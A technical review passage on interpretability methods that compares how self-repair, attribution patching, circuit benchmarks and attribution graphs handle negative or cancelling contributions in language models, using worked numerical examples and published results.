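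A signed score in the intact model shows how strongly a neuron opposes the right answer, but not how much of that opposition depends on the core. Two neurons in layer 31 of Mistral have scores of −4.01 and −1.52. Inverting the core raises these to −3.09 and +0.07, so only the first neuron still opposes the right answer. Its score rises less because most of its opposition comes from sources other than the core.

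A score near zero can be just as misleading. For another Mistral neuron, the fitted line has an own contribution of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093. The two nearly cancel in the intact model, leaving +0.002, but the contribution rises to +0.095 at a dose of 0 and +0.188 at −1. Someone relying on either a signed score or a magnitude score would dismiss this neuron, although it starts to support the answer as soon as the core's signal weakens.

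### The dose law on the indirect-object task

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on attention heads that other researchers had identified. In GPT-2 small, they used two of the name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. They changed the dose by exchanging the two names in 300 pairs of prompts, and measured ten heads in later layers.

Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had by far the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, which is 71% of the total for the seven. The backup name mover L11H2 was next, at −0.13. Much of the recovery after damage to the name movers may therefore come from one head suppressing the right name less, and a smaller part from the backup heads copying it.

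L11H10, the other negative name mover, didn't fit at first because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. It responds to the core largely through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues set L10H7 to the same dose as the core, L11H10's response became nearly linear, with a clearly negative gain, which shows that one suppressing head can hide another's response.

### One cause or several?

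Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, a gain already present in the intact model. Their strongest evidence is the gradual response, which is hard to explain if components only switch on after damage. The gains also have some basis in the model's weights, since components whose input weights align closely with the core's output tend to have larger gains (rank correlations of 0.55–0.82). This measure ignores the sign of the alignment, so it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also correlates with the components' contributions in the intact model about as well as with their gains.

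But a head can have a negative gain without ever opposing the right answer. Suppose a backup head's own contribution is +1 and its gain is −1. It contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the core is neutral and 2 when the core is inverted, so it takes over gradually as the core's signal disappears. The law describes how such a head responds but not why, since a head that relaxes its suppression and one that supplies the missing answer could follow the same line.

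The second kind would fit a proposal by Rushing and Nanda that later components correct what is still missing from the current prediction. They note that heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, which is evidence against the proposal as a general rule.

Normalization also contributes to self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in three strong counterweights, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues exchanged activations, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting them usually does. They acknowledge that their check doesn't apply to deletion.

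The dose law is therefore good evidence that much self-repair by later components is a gradual response already built into the intact model, but weak evidence that self-repair has a single cause. The main experiments test only one kind of question, with single-token answers, and components chosen for their connection to that question. Ahmad and colleagues also can't rule out components elsewhere that have almost no gain in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Researchers could settle this by varying the dose for heads on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found the response very irregular.

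### When either of two paths is enough

Removing a component can also leave the output unchanged when two paths lead to the same component and either is enough to activate it. This can happen even if no component opposes another or changes what it writes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an AND gate both inputs are necessary, and in an ADDER gate each contributes separately.

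Suppose inputs A and B are both 1, and removing an input sets it to 0:

| Gate | Output | Fall after removing A | Fall after removing both | Rise after restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | min(1, A + B) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | A × B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | A + B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the OR gate, each input has an ablation score of 0, although the two together produce the entire output. The gradient for each input is also 0, as in the earlier example of a neuron at its ceiling. Integrated gradients, with zeros as the reference, would instead give each input ½.

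Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for OR gates in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They compared connections that mattered when removed from a normal run with connections that mattered when restored in a run on an altered prompt. Those that mattered only when restored count as OR connections. Removing one of them barely changed the model's output distribution, as expected, because the method identifies them partly by their small effect on removal. The results still show that connections with this pattern exist in a real model, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that these connections typically link several backup paths for the same function.

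Removing connections one after another, without putting any back, can reveal part of an OR gate. The first path looks unnecessary, but once it is gone, the second becomes essential. The search therefore keeps only one path, and which one it keeps can depend on the order of removal. This may partly explain why Oskin's searches from different starting points sometimes found small sufficient sets with no components in common.

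Removing components in pairs would reveal OR gates with two sufficient paths, but even Oskin's main model has about a billion pairs. It would also miss an OR gate with a third sufficient path. Restoring one input at a time finds every input to an OR gate without testing combinations, but it misses the inputs to an AND gate, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues combine it with removal.

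## Ranking connections when searching for circuits

Testing connections by removing or restoring them takes at least one run of the model per connection. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once. It gives each connection a signed number, and a researcher then has to decide whether to include connections with large negative numbers in the circuit.

### Activation patching and its linear estimate

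Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. For example, the original prompt might ask which country Barcelona is in, and the reference prompt might ask the same about Beijing. To patch a single connection, researchers change only what one later component reads from an earlier one.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Patching each of them would take a separate run. Attribution patching needs only two forward runs and one backward pass:

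score of connection u → v = (u's output on the original prompt − u's output on the reference prompt) · (gradient of the target score at v's input)

Suppose component u writes (2, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 3) on the reference prompt, a difference of (1, −2). If the gradient at the input of component v is (0.5, −0.1), the connection from u to v scores +0.7. If the gradient at the input of component w is (0.5, 0.4), the connection from u to w scores −0.3. So u supports the target through v and opposes it through w. If u has no other connections, its own score is the sum, +0.4, which hides the negative connection to w.

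The estimate extends the slope at the original prompt in a straight line, so it can miss effects where the function is flat, as in the earlier example of a neuron at its ceiling. A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

### Ranking by value or by size

Suppose five connections have scores of +4, +3, −3.5, +1 and −0.5, and their effects add up. The full model's target score is 4, and patching all five connections would reduce it to 0. The table gives the target score of the circuits that the two rankings produce.

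| Connections kept | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

The signed ranking adds the connections that lower the score last, so its circuits can score up to twice as high as the full model. The absolute ranking produces circuits that score close to the full model with three or four connections. With two, it includes the connection that raises the score most and the one that lowers it most, which nearly cancel, so the score is close to zero.

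Ranking connections by the absolute value of their scores is common. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) both keep the connections with the largest absolute scores.

### Logit differences, divergences and ACDC

The choice of output measure also affects which connections the search keeps. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search method of Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backward. It patches one connection at a time and permanently removes the connection if patching it barely worsens the output measure. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that this requires one forward pass per candidate connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,923 of them in this scheme.

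When ACDC uses the KL divergence from the full model's output, removing a strongly supporting or strongly opposing connection increases the divergence, so ACDC keeps both kinds. When it maximizes the logit difference instead, removing an opposing connection counts as an improvement.

The results on the indirect-object task fit this. Conmy and colleagues didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold when they used the logit difference. They did find them using the divergence, but only at a threshold so low that the search kept 443 connections, including many to heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't linked to the task. Conmy and colleagues consider the divergence better in this case but still far from optimal.

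The opposing heads go missing because the rule for cutting connections treats every rise in the logit difference as harmless. The logit difference itself does reflect these heads, since it rises when they are cut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ACDC with a different rule, which cuts a connection only if the absolute change in the measure is below the threshold. That rule would treat a connection whose removal raises the logit difference by 1 the same as one whose removal lowers it by 1.

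A divergence doesn't work with plain attribution patching. It is zero for the intact model and positive for any other output, so its slope at the original prompt is zero, and every connection would get a score of zero.

### Two measures of a good circuit: CPR and CMD

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare circuit-finding methods. They argue that earlier studies mixed up two goals: finding the components that help a model with a task, and finding every component that affects its performance, for better or worse. The benchmark has a separate metric for each goal. Both metrics start from a circuit's faithfulness:

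f = (circuit's logit difference − empty circuit's) / (full model's logit difference − empty circuit's)

In the empty circuit, every connection carries its value from the reference prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plot it against size.

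- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under this curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

The benchmark ranks connections by signed score for CPR, which measures performance, and by absolute score for CMD, which measures closeness to the model. The five-connection example shows why. Averaged over the five sizes, faithfulness is 1.525 for the signed ranking and 0.825 for the absolute one, so the signed ranking is better for CPR. The average distance from 1 is 0.525 for the signed ranking and 0.225 for the absolute one, so the absolute ranking is better for CMD.

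A ranking can therefore reach a high CPR with circuits that don't behave like the full model. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, a standard signed ranking reaches a CPR of 5.6, which means that its circuits, averaged over sizes, recover more than five times the full model's logit difference. This is possible only if the circuits leave out components that strongly reduce it.

A low CMD doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes the opponents, either. In the example, the circuit with only the first connection has a faithfulness of exactly 1, because the other four cancel each other out.

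The table gives CMD on the indirect-object task for several ways of scoring connections. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching only on the two smaller models because of the compute it requires.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
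| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Attribution patching did much better than exact patching on Qwen, although it only estimates what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples. They also note that the effect of patching one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together, a limitation of both methods.

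Information Flow Routes, whose scores are never negative, did worse than random scores on Llama. This may be because the method doesn't consider which output the circuit should explain. The missing sign probably isn't the reason, since CMD rankings ignore signs anyway.

### Too many opponents

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry in a competition built on the benchmark, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) observe that ranking connections by absolute score can select too many negative ones and make a circuit less faithful. The two-connection circuit in the example has this problem. They address it with a positive-negative ratio, which reserves part of the circuit for connections with positive scores. With a ratio of 0.6 and room for 100 connections, they first take the 60 with the highest positive scores, then fill the other 40 places with the remaining connections that have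 the largest absolute scores.

They also found that some signs are unstable. When they recomputed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the share was 6.5%.

To filter out such connections, they used bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the same data with replacement. They kept a connection only if a confidence interval around its average score lay entirely beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side. They calculated the interval as the mean ± 1.96σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation across ten samples. But σ already estimates the uncertainty of a score computed on the whole dataset, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. The filter is therefore more lenient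 than its nominal 95% confidence level suggests.

The table shows how each change affects CMD, where lower is better. The results come from validation data, which Nikankin and colleagues also used to choose the ratio for each case.

| Model and task | Absolute ranking | With ratio | With bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
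| Gemma-2, indirect object | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

The ratio improved three of the six results and made the other three worse. Bootstrapping improved only two and made results on Qwen much worse, perhaps because even large circuits can't include the connections it filters out. But for CPR, bootstrapping improved all six results, for example from 2.26 to 2.62 for Qwen on the indirect-object task. A connection with an unstable sign is a poor choice when the aim is to select supporting connections, but the full model still uses it.

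For the final CMD test, Nikankin and colleagues combined the ratio with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score instead of adding connections one by one. The combined method beat plain absolute ranking in four of six cases, but only by 1–5%. In those four cases, the ratio had made no difference on the validation data once they used integer programming. In the other two, the ratio had lowered CMD on the validation data, but the combined method did worse than plain absolute ranking on the test data. The test therefore provides little evidence that the ratio solves the problem of surplus opponents.

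The optimizer found circuits with much higher total scores than the step-by-step method did, but those circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores may not match the connections' true importance closely enough.

### When a strong component gets a score near zero

Both rankings miss a component whose estimated score is wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such false negatives in attribution patching.

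A linear estimate of the effect of patching can be wrong when attention is saturated. If an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the vectors that determine it barely affects the weight, but the larger change from patching can affect it a lot. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights with the patched vectors and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the model.

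The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so patching the component would show a true effect of +0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is +0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

Their solution, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer's influence at a time:

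1. Set the gradient that flows back through one layer's output to zero, which removes every path through that layer from the estimate.
2. Recompute the scores of all components.
3. Repeat this for each of the L layers, add up the absolute values of each component's scores, and divide by L − 1. (Dropping a component's own layer always gives it a score of zero.)

Suppose a model has 24 layers and the indirect effect of −4.95 runs entirely through layer 8. Dropping layer 8 gives a score of 5, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 layers gives 0.05. The result is (5 + 22 × 0.05) / 23 = 0.27, more than five times the original estimate. The new score is still below the true effect, but the component now ranks much higher.

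The absolute values matter when two indirect paths cancel. Suppose a path through layer 8 contributes +5, a path through layer 12 contributes −4.95, and there is no direct effect. Dropping layer 8 gives −4.95 and dropping layer 12 gives +5. A signed average would cancel these again and give 0.05, while the average of absolute values is 0.48.

The score no longer shows whether the component supports or opposes the output. Kramár and colleagues accept this because they use the scores only to decide what to check first. They then patch the top-ranked components one by one to measure each signed effect properly. This step rules out false positives with some extra runs, but it may never reveal false negatives.

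On the prompt about Barcelona, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons in Pythia-12B that plain attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. This is good evidence that their direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

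GradDrop matters less when ranking connections, because paths that leave a component through different connections get separate scores. In the first example, the connection to the output would score +5 and the connection to layer 8 −4.95. Kramár and colleagues therefore leave GradDrop out of the version of their method they recommend for connections.

### Cancellation across prompts

Effects can also cancel when researchers average over prompts. If a component contributes +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, its average contribution is 0, but the average size of its contribution is 2. Researchers who rank components by absolute value can therefore miss this one if they take absolute values after averaging, or rank it near the top if they take them before.

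Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation is common on the indirect-object task. They take absolute values before averaging so that imprecise estimates with opposite signs don't hide a component. But they define a component's true importance as the size of its average effect, so their final check would discard the component in this example. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* averages before taking absolute values even in the ranking itself.

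Averaging also makes GradDrop less useful, because the cancellation it corrects varies between prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop mainly for single pairs of prompts. They also use activation patching as ground truth, so their test doesn't count a component as missed if self-repair makes its patching effect small.

### Inhibition heads lost at high sparsity

A component can also drop out because its individual score really is small. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports this for the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which steer attention away from the repeated name (the subject, or S) in the indirect-object task. Despite their name, these heads support the right answer, so a signed ranking wouldn't group them with components that oppose it. They drop out of small circuits because attribution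 patching gives them low scores.

Gu and colleagues first use attribution patching to discard only the connections with the lowest absolute scores. They then train a mask on the remaining connections to match the full model's output with as few connections as possible. The table compares circuits that leave out about 94% of the connections. Accuracy measures agreement with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

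| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Trained mask | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid keeps four S-inhibition heads, some of which attribution patching alone loses. It takes 46% less time than training a mask on all connections, but its circuit is slightly less accurate. The evidence comes from one task in one small model.

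### Learning the order directly

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking instead of estimating effects. At each training step, they choose a random circuit size k. A soft mask favors the k highest-scoring components and moves the others toward their values from the reference prompt. Training then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because k varies, the method learns a single ranking that has to work for both small and large circuits.

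These scores can be negative, but they aren't signed attributions. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so a negative score doesn't mean that a component opposes the output. Components that oppose the output should end up at the bottom, since including them lowers the logit difference, but no point in the ranking separates them from the components that support it.

The method leads the benchmark's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This is strong evidence that it finds components that raise the logit difference, but much weaker evidence about how the full model works, because CPR gives higher scores to circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's.

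Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out this flaw themselves. They add that CPR gives most weight to large circuits, so a random order scores about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They therefore also measure compactness, the share of examples on which a circuit ranks the original answer above the reference prompt's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Compactness can't exceed 1 and gives small circuits more weight. Their method's lead largely disappears on this measure. The method beats integrated gradients for some types of component and comes close behind for others. Leaving out opponents doesn't lower a circuit's compactness either, as long as the circuit still ranks the original answer higher.

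### Scores without a sign, and global thresholds

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components without reference prompts or signs. They compute gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, find the main directions these gradients share, and score each component by how much of those directions' squared length it accounts for. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. But reversing the sign of the loss would leave every score unchanged, so the ranking can't separate name movers from negative name movers.

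*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) criticizes earlier selection methods because they can ignore inhibitory connections. Its method applies one threshold to the contributions of all connections in the model, along with a statistical test that limits false discoveries. Whether a global threshold keeps inhibitory connections depends on whether it applies to the size of each contribution or to its signed value. With a threshold of 2, a connection that contributes −3 is kept in the first case and dropped in the second.

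## Attribution graphs: signed edges, unsigned pruning and features that are switched off

The circuits in the previous section consist of heads, neurons and connections that matter for a whole task. An attribution graph instead traces one prediction on one prompt, and most of its nodes are features, which people can often interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calculates a signed number for every connection in such a graph but ignores the signs when deciding which parts to keep.

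### Building the graph

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers with a much larger set of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If its input exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. Few features are active at once. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, an average of 235 out of 30 million features were active per token.

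Building a graph for a prompt takes four steps:

1. Run the model and record its attention weights, its normalization scales and the active features.
2. Replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder. Add whatever the transcoder gets wrong as fixed "error nodes", so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalization scales at their recorded values. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold.
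4. For every source s and later target t, calculate the edge as (activation of s) × (weight from s to t). The weight adds up all routes from s to t through attention heads and residual connections that don't pass through another feature.

The edges into a feature add up to its input. If they are +6, +3 and −4, the input is 5, and it would be 9 without the third source. In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the logit of "basketball" and negative edges to the logit of "football".

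Like DecompX and DePass, the method exactly describes a frozen copy of the model, which may not work the way the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer research model with the transcoder in place, but without error nodes or frozen values, it predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by changing features in the original model.

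### Pruning by unsigned influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues prune it:

1. Replace every edge by its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to one.
3. Multiply the edges along each path from a node to the output, and add up the results for all paths. This sum is the node's influence. If N is the matrix of normalized edges, the matrix N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I gives the influence of every node on every other. For several output tokens, weight the influence on each by the token's probability.
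4. Keep the highest-ranked nodes that together hold 80% of the total influence.
5. Score each remaining edge by its normalized size times the influence of its target, and keep the edges that make up 98% of the total.

This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. On one prompt about an acronym, the 80% threshold kept 55 nodes and a 95% threshold kept 236.

To check the influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the resulting KL divergence in the model's output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the later feature's activation. This is good evidence that influence measures how much a feature matters. The tests don't measure the direction of its effect, because KL divergence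 has no sign and the researchers took the absolute value of the change in activation.

Multiplying nonnegative matrices can also make scores insensitive to the target, as Sixt and colleagues proved for long chains. The problem should be smaller here because the paths are short, averaging 2.3 edges in one example. But even on a single edge, a feature that raises "basketball" by 3 and lowers "football" by 3 has the same absolute effect on both.

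### A source with high influence and no net effect

Suppose feature S is the only input to features P and Q, and feature T is the only input to feature R. The edges into the output logit are +3 from P, −3 from Q and +2 from R, so the logit is 2. Removing S would switch off both P and Q, but the logit would still be 2.

The normalized edges into the logit are 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. S has an influence of 3/8 through P and another 3/8 through Q. The last column of the table shows a variant that Ameisen and colleagues also mention, which sets negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values.

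| Feature | Net effect on the logit | Influence, absolute edges | Influence, negative edges set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| P | +3 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Q | −3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| T | +2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| R | +2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

With absolute edges, S, P and Q hold 75% of the total influence, and adding either T or R would exceed the 80% limit. The pruned graph therefore keeps the three features whose effects cancel and drops the two that account for the whole logit. Setting negative edges to zero is also misleading, because it removes Q and makes S appear to support the logit.

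A designer might still want to keep S because it drives two large effects that happen to cancel on this prompt. On another prompt, something else might switch off Q, and S would then raise the logit by 3. The edges that survive pruning also keep their signs in the displayed graph, so a reader can see that P and Q have opposite effects. Using absolute values also avoids the enormous shares that signed values can produce when the inputs to a node nearly cancel, as in the component counts.

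Pruning doesn't preserve every conflict, though, because each edge is already a signed sum over routes through different attention heads. If S raised P's input by 4 through one head and lowered it by 4 through another, the edge from S to P would be zero, and taking its absolute value wouldn't recover the two effects. Two opposing effects can therefore produce a high influence score if they pass through two features, but none if they pass through two heads.

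### Features that are switched off

Suppose a feature gets +5 from sources that are active by default and −6 from an inhibiting feature. Its total input is −1, so it stays inactive. Attribution graphs contain only active features, so this feature is missing, along with both its incoming edges. If the inhibition had been −3, the feature could have been active at 2, and the graph could have shown the negative edge. An attribution graph can therefore show that one feature weakened another, but not that it switched the other off.

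The calculation still works for an inactive feature if a researcher chooses it as the target. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which builds attribution graphs for models that generate images, explains a feature's input before the threshold is applied. That input divides exactly among its sources even when it is negative.

Choosing among tens of millions of inactive features is the harder problem. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar prompts and examining the features active on at least one of them. They also suggest looking for features that a single ablation would activate.

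### How Claude 3.5 Haiku recognizes a familiar name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares similar prompts to study when Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and replies that it can't find a record of such a person. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it guesses "Pickleball".

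In the graph for the apology, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly to apologize. Features that are active on chat prompts in general activate this group, so it seems to be on by default. A group of "unknown name" features activates it further.

When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball" and its "can't answer" features are inactive or only weakly active, so a graph for "Basketball" could omit them. Lindsey and colleagues knew from the Batkin prompt which features to look for, and traced their inputs on the Jordan prompt. They found that features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" features. Recognizing the name therefore both promotes "Basketball" and prevents a refusal.

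Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model and extended the test to questions about academic papers. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, the model responds that it can't confidently name one, but when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it names a famous paper he didn't write.

| Question about | Change to the model | Result |
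|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate "known answer/entity" features | Names a seemingly random sport, or even chess |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes answers with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Doesn't refuse |
| Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer/entity" features | Eventually refuses |

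Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active on the Karpathy question without any intervention, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognized the name and suppressed its refusal even though it didn't know any of Karpathy's papers.

The changed answers are good evidence that these features can prevent a refusal. The changes in the "can't answer" features are weaker evidence, because the intervention method holds some layers at preset values, which can force direct effects to match the graph. The account is also incomplete, since activating the "unknown name" features should have helped to cause a refusal on the Jordan prompt but wasn't enough. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues chose this case from their successes,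 and say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When a small graph leaves out suppression

A graph can also omit suppression because the search that produced it selected only for a high score on the answer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts called subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. They searched for a small set of subcomponents that could predict "her" with the rest removed, and found a set of six that gives it a probability of 89.5%.

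Bushnaq and colleagues then tested whether the other subcomponents were irrelevant. They used an optimization procedure to choose how much of each one to put back, to make "her" as unlikely as possible, and its probability fell below 0.05%. When they used this adversarial test during the search, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability of "her" was 44.3%.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but fail to suppress pathways toward other words. The test shows that these six don't fully account for the prediction, but not that each of the other 144 suppresses other words, because some may support "her" in other ways. The procedure can also create combinations that never occur when the model runs normally, such as restoring subcomponents that work against "her" without the parts that usually offset them.

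### Sums over positions and texts

The graphs described so far keep each token position separate. An image has many more positions than a short prompt, so Mazur and colleagues start with a median of about 10,000 nodes when they graph a feature in the image part of their main model. To simplify the graph, they merge all copies of a feature across positions and add their signed contributions before pruning. If a feature contributes +5 at one position and −4.8 at another, the merged edge is +0.2, and pruning will probably remove it.

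Mazur and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't find it to be the limiting factor in their case studies. They also store a map of where each feature is active, but the map doesn't show where a merged feature's effect is positive or negative.

Contributions can also cancel in a sum over a whole dataset, as they do in averages over prompts. On each text, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the effect of one subcomponent on another as gradient times activation, multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the source matters there. They add these signed effects over all texts and positions, and also compute an "absolute" version to catch strong effects that this sum would hide.

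However, the absolute version explains the absolute value of the target's activation rather than adding up the absolute values of the effects. Taking the target's absolute value reverses the sign of an effect when the target's activation is negative and changes nothing otherwise. The table shows this for two texts.

| Target's activation on the two texts | Source's effects | Signed sum | "Absolute" version | Sum of absolute effects |
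|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −5 | +2 and −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| +5 and +5 | +2 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, the source pushes the target away from zero on both texts, and the absolute version adds the two effects. In the second row, the source strengthens the target on one text and weakens it on the other, so the effects still cancel in the absolute version. Only the last column measures total influence irrespective of sign, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe the absolute version that way.

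Complete inhibition is even harder to find in a dataset. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a fixed weight V between any two features, but many large weights connect features that are never active together. To filter out these connections, they multiply V by a measure of joint activity:

filtered weight = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target. If the source always switches the target off, the product aₛaₜ is always zero, so the filtered weight is also zero, however negative V is. Ameisen and colleagues note that this method handles inhibition badly.

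Researchers can also count small patterns, called motifs, across many graphs. In a feedforward loop, A affects C both directly and through B. In a count over 99 attribution graphs, every graph had more of these loops than expected by chance. But such a count uses only the presence and direction of edges, so it doesn't distinguish loops whose two routes reinforce each other from loops whose routes conflict. Six strong loops examined in a graph about the capital of Texas included one inhibitory edge, through which a general "say a capital" feature weakened a later feature of the same kind. One graph is too little evidence to judge how common inhibition is.

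### Explaining where a head attends

Frozen attention weights leave another gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address it by explaining the score that a head gives each position before the softmax. Apart from terms for biases and errors, this score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢ · Wvⱼ)

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and vector of a feature at the attending position, bⱼ and vⱼ are the activation and vector of a feature at the attended position, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Each pair of features contributes a signed number. Kamath and colleagues also divide each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it.

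This helped to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Fairly similar features at the word "banana" fed into the answer both times, so the features alone didn't explain the difference. But the edges ran through "concordance" heads for yellow and "discordance" heads for red. Together, the banana and yellow features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the banana and red features did the reverse.

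Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, but only in the input that determines where these heads attend. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No", so the signs correctly predicted the effect of the intervention, at least in this example.

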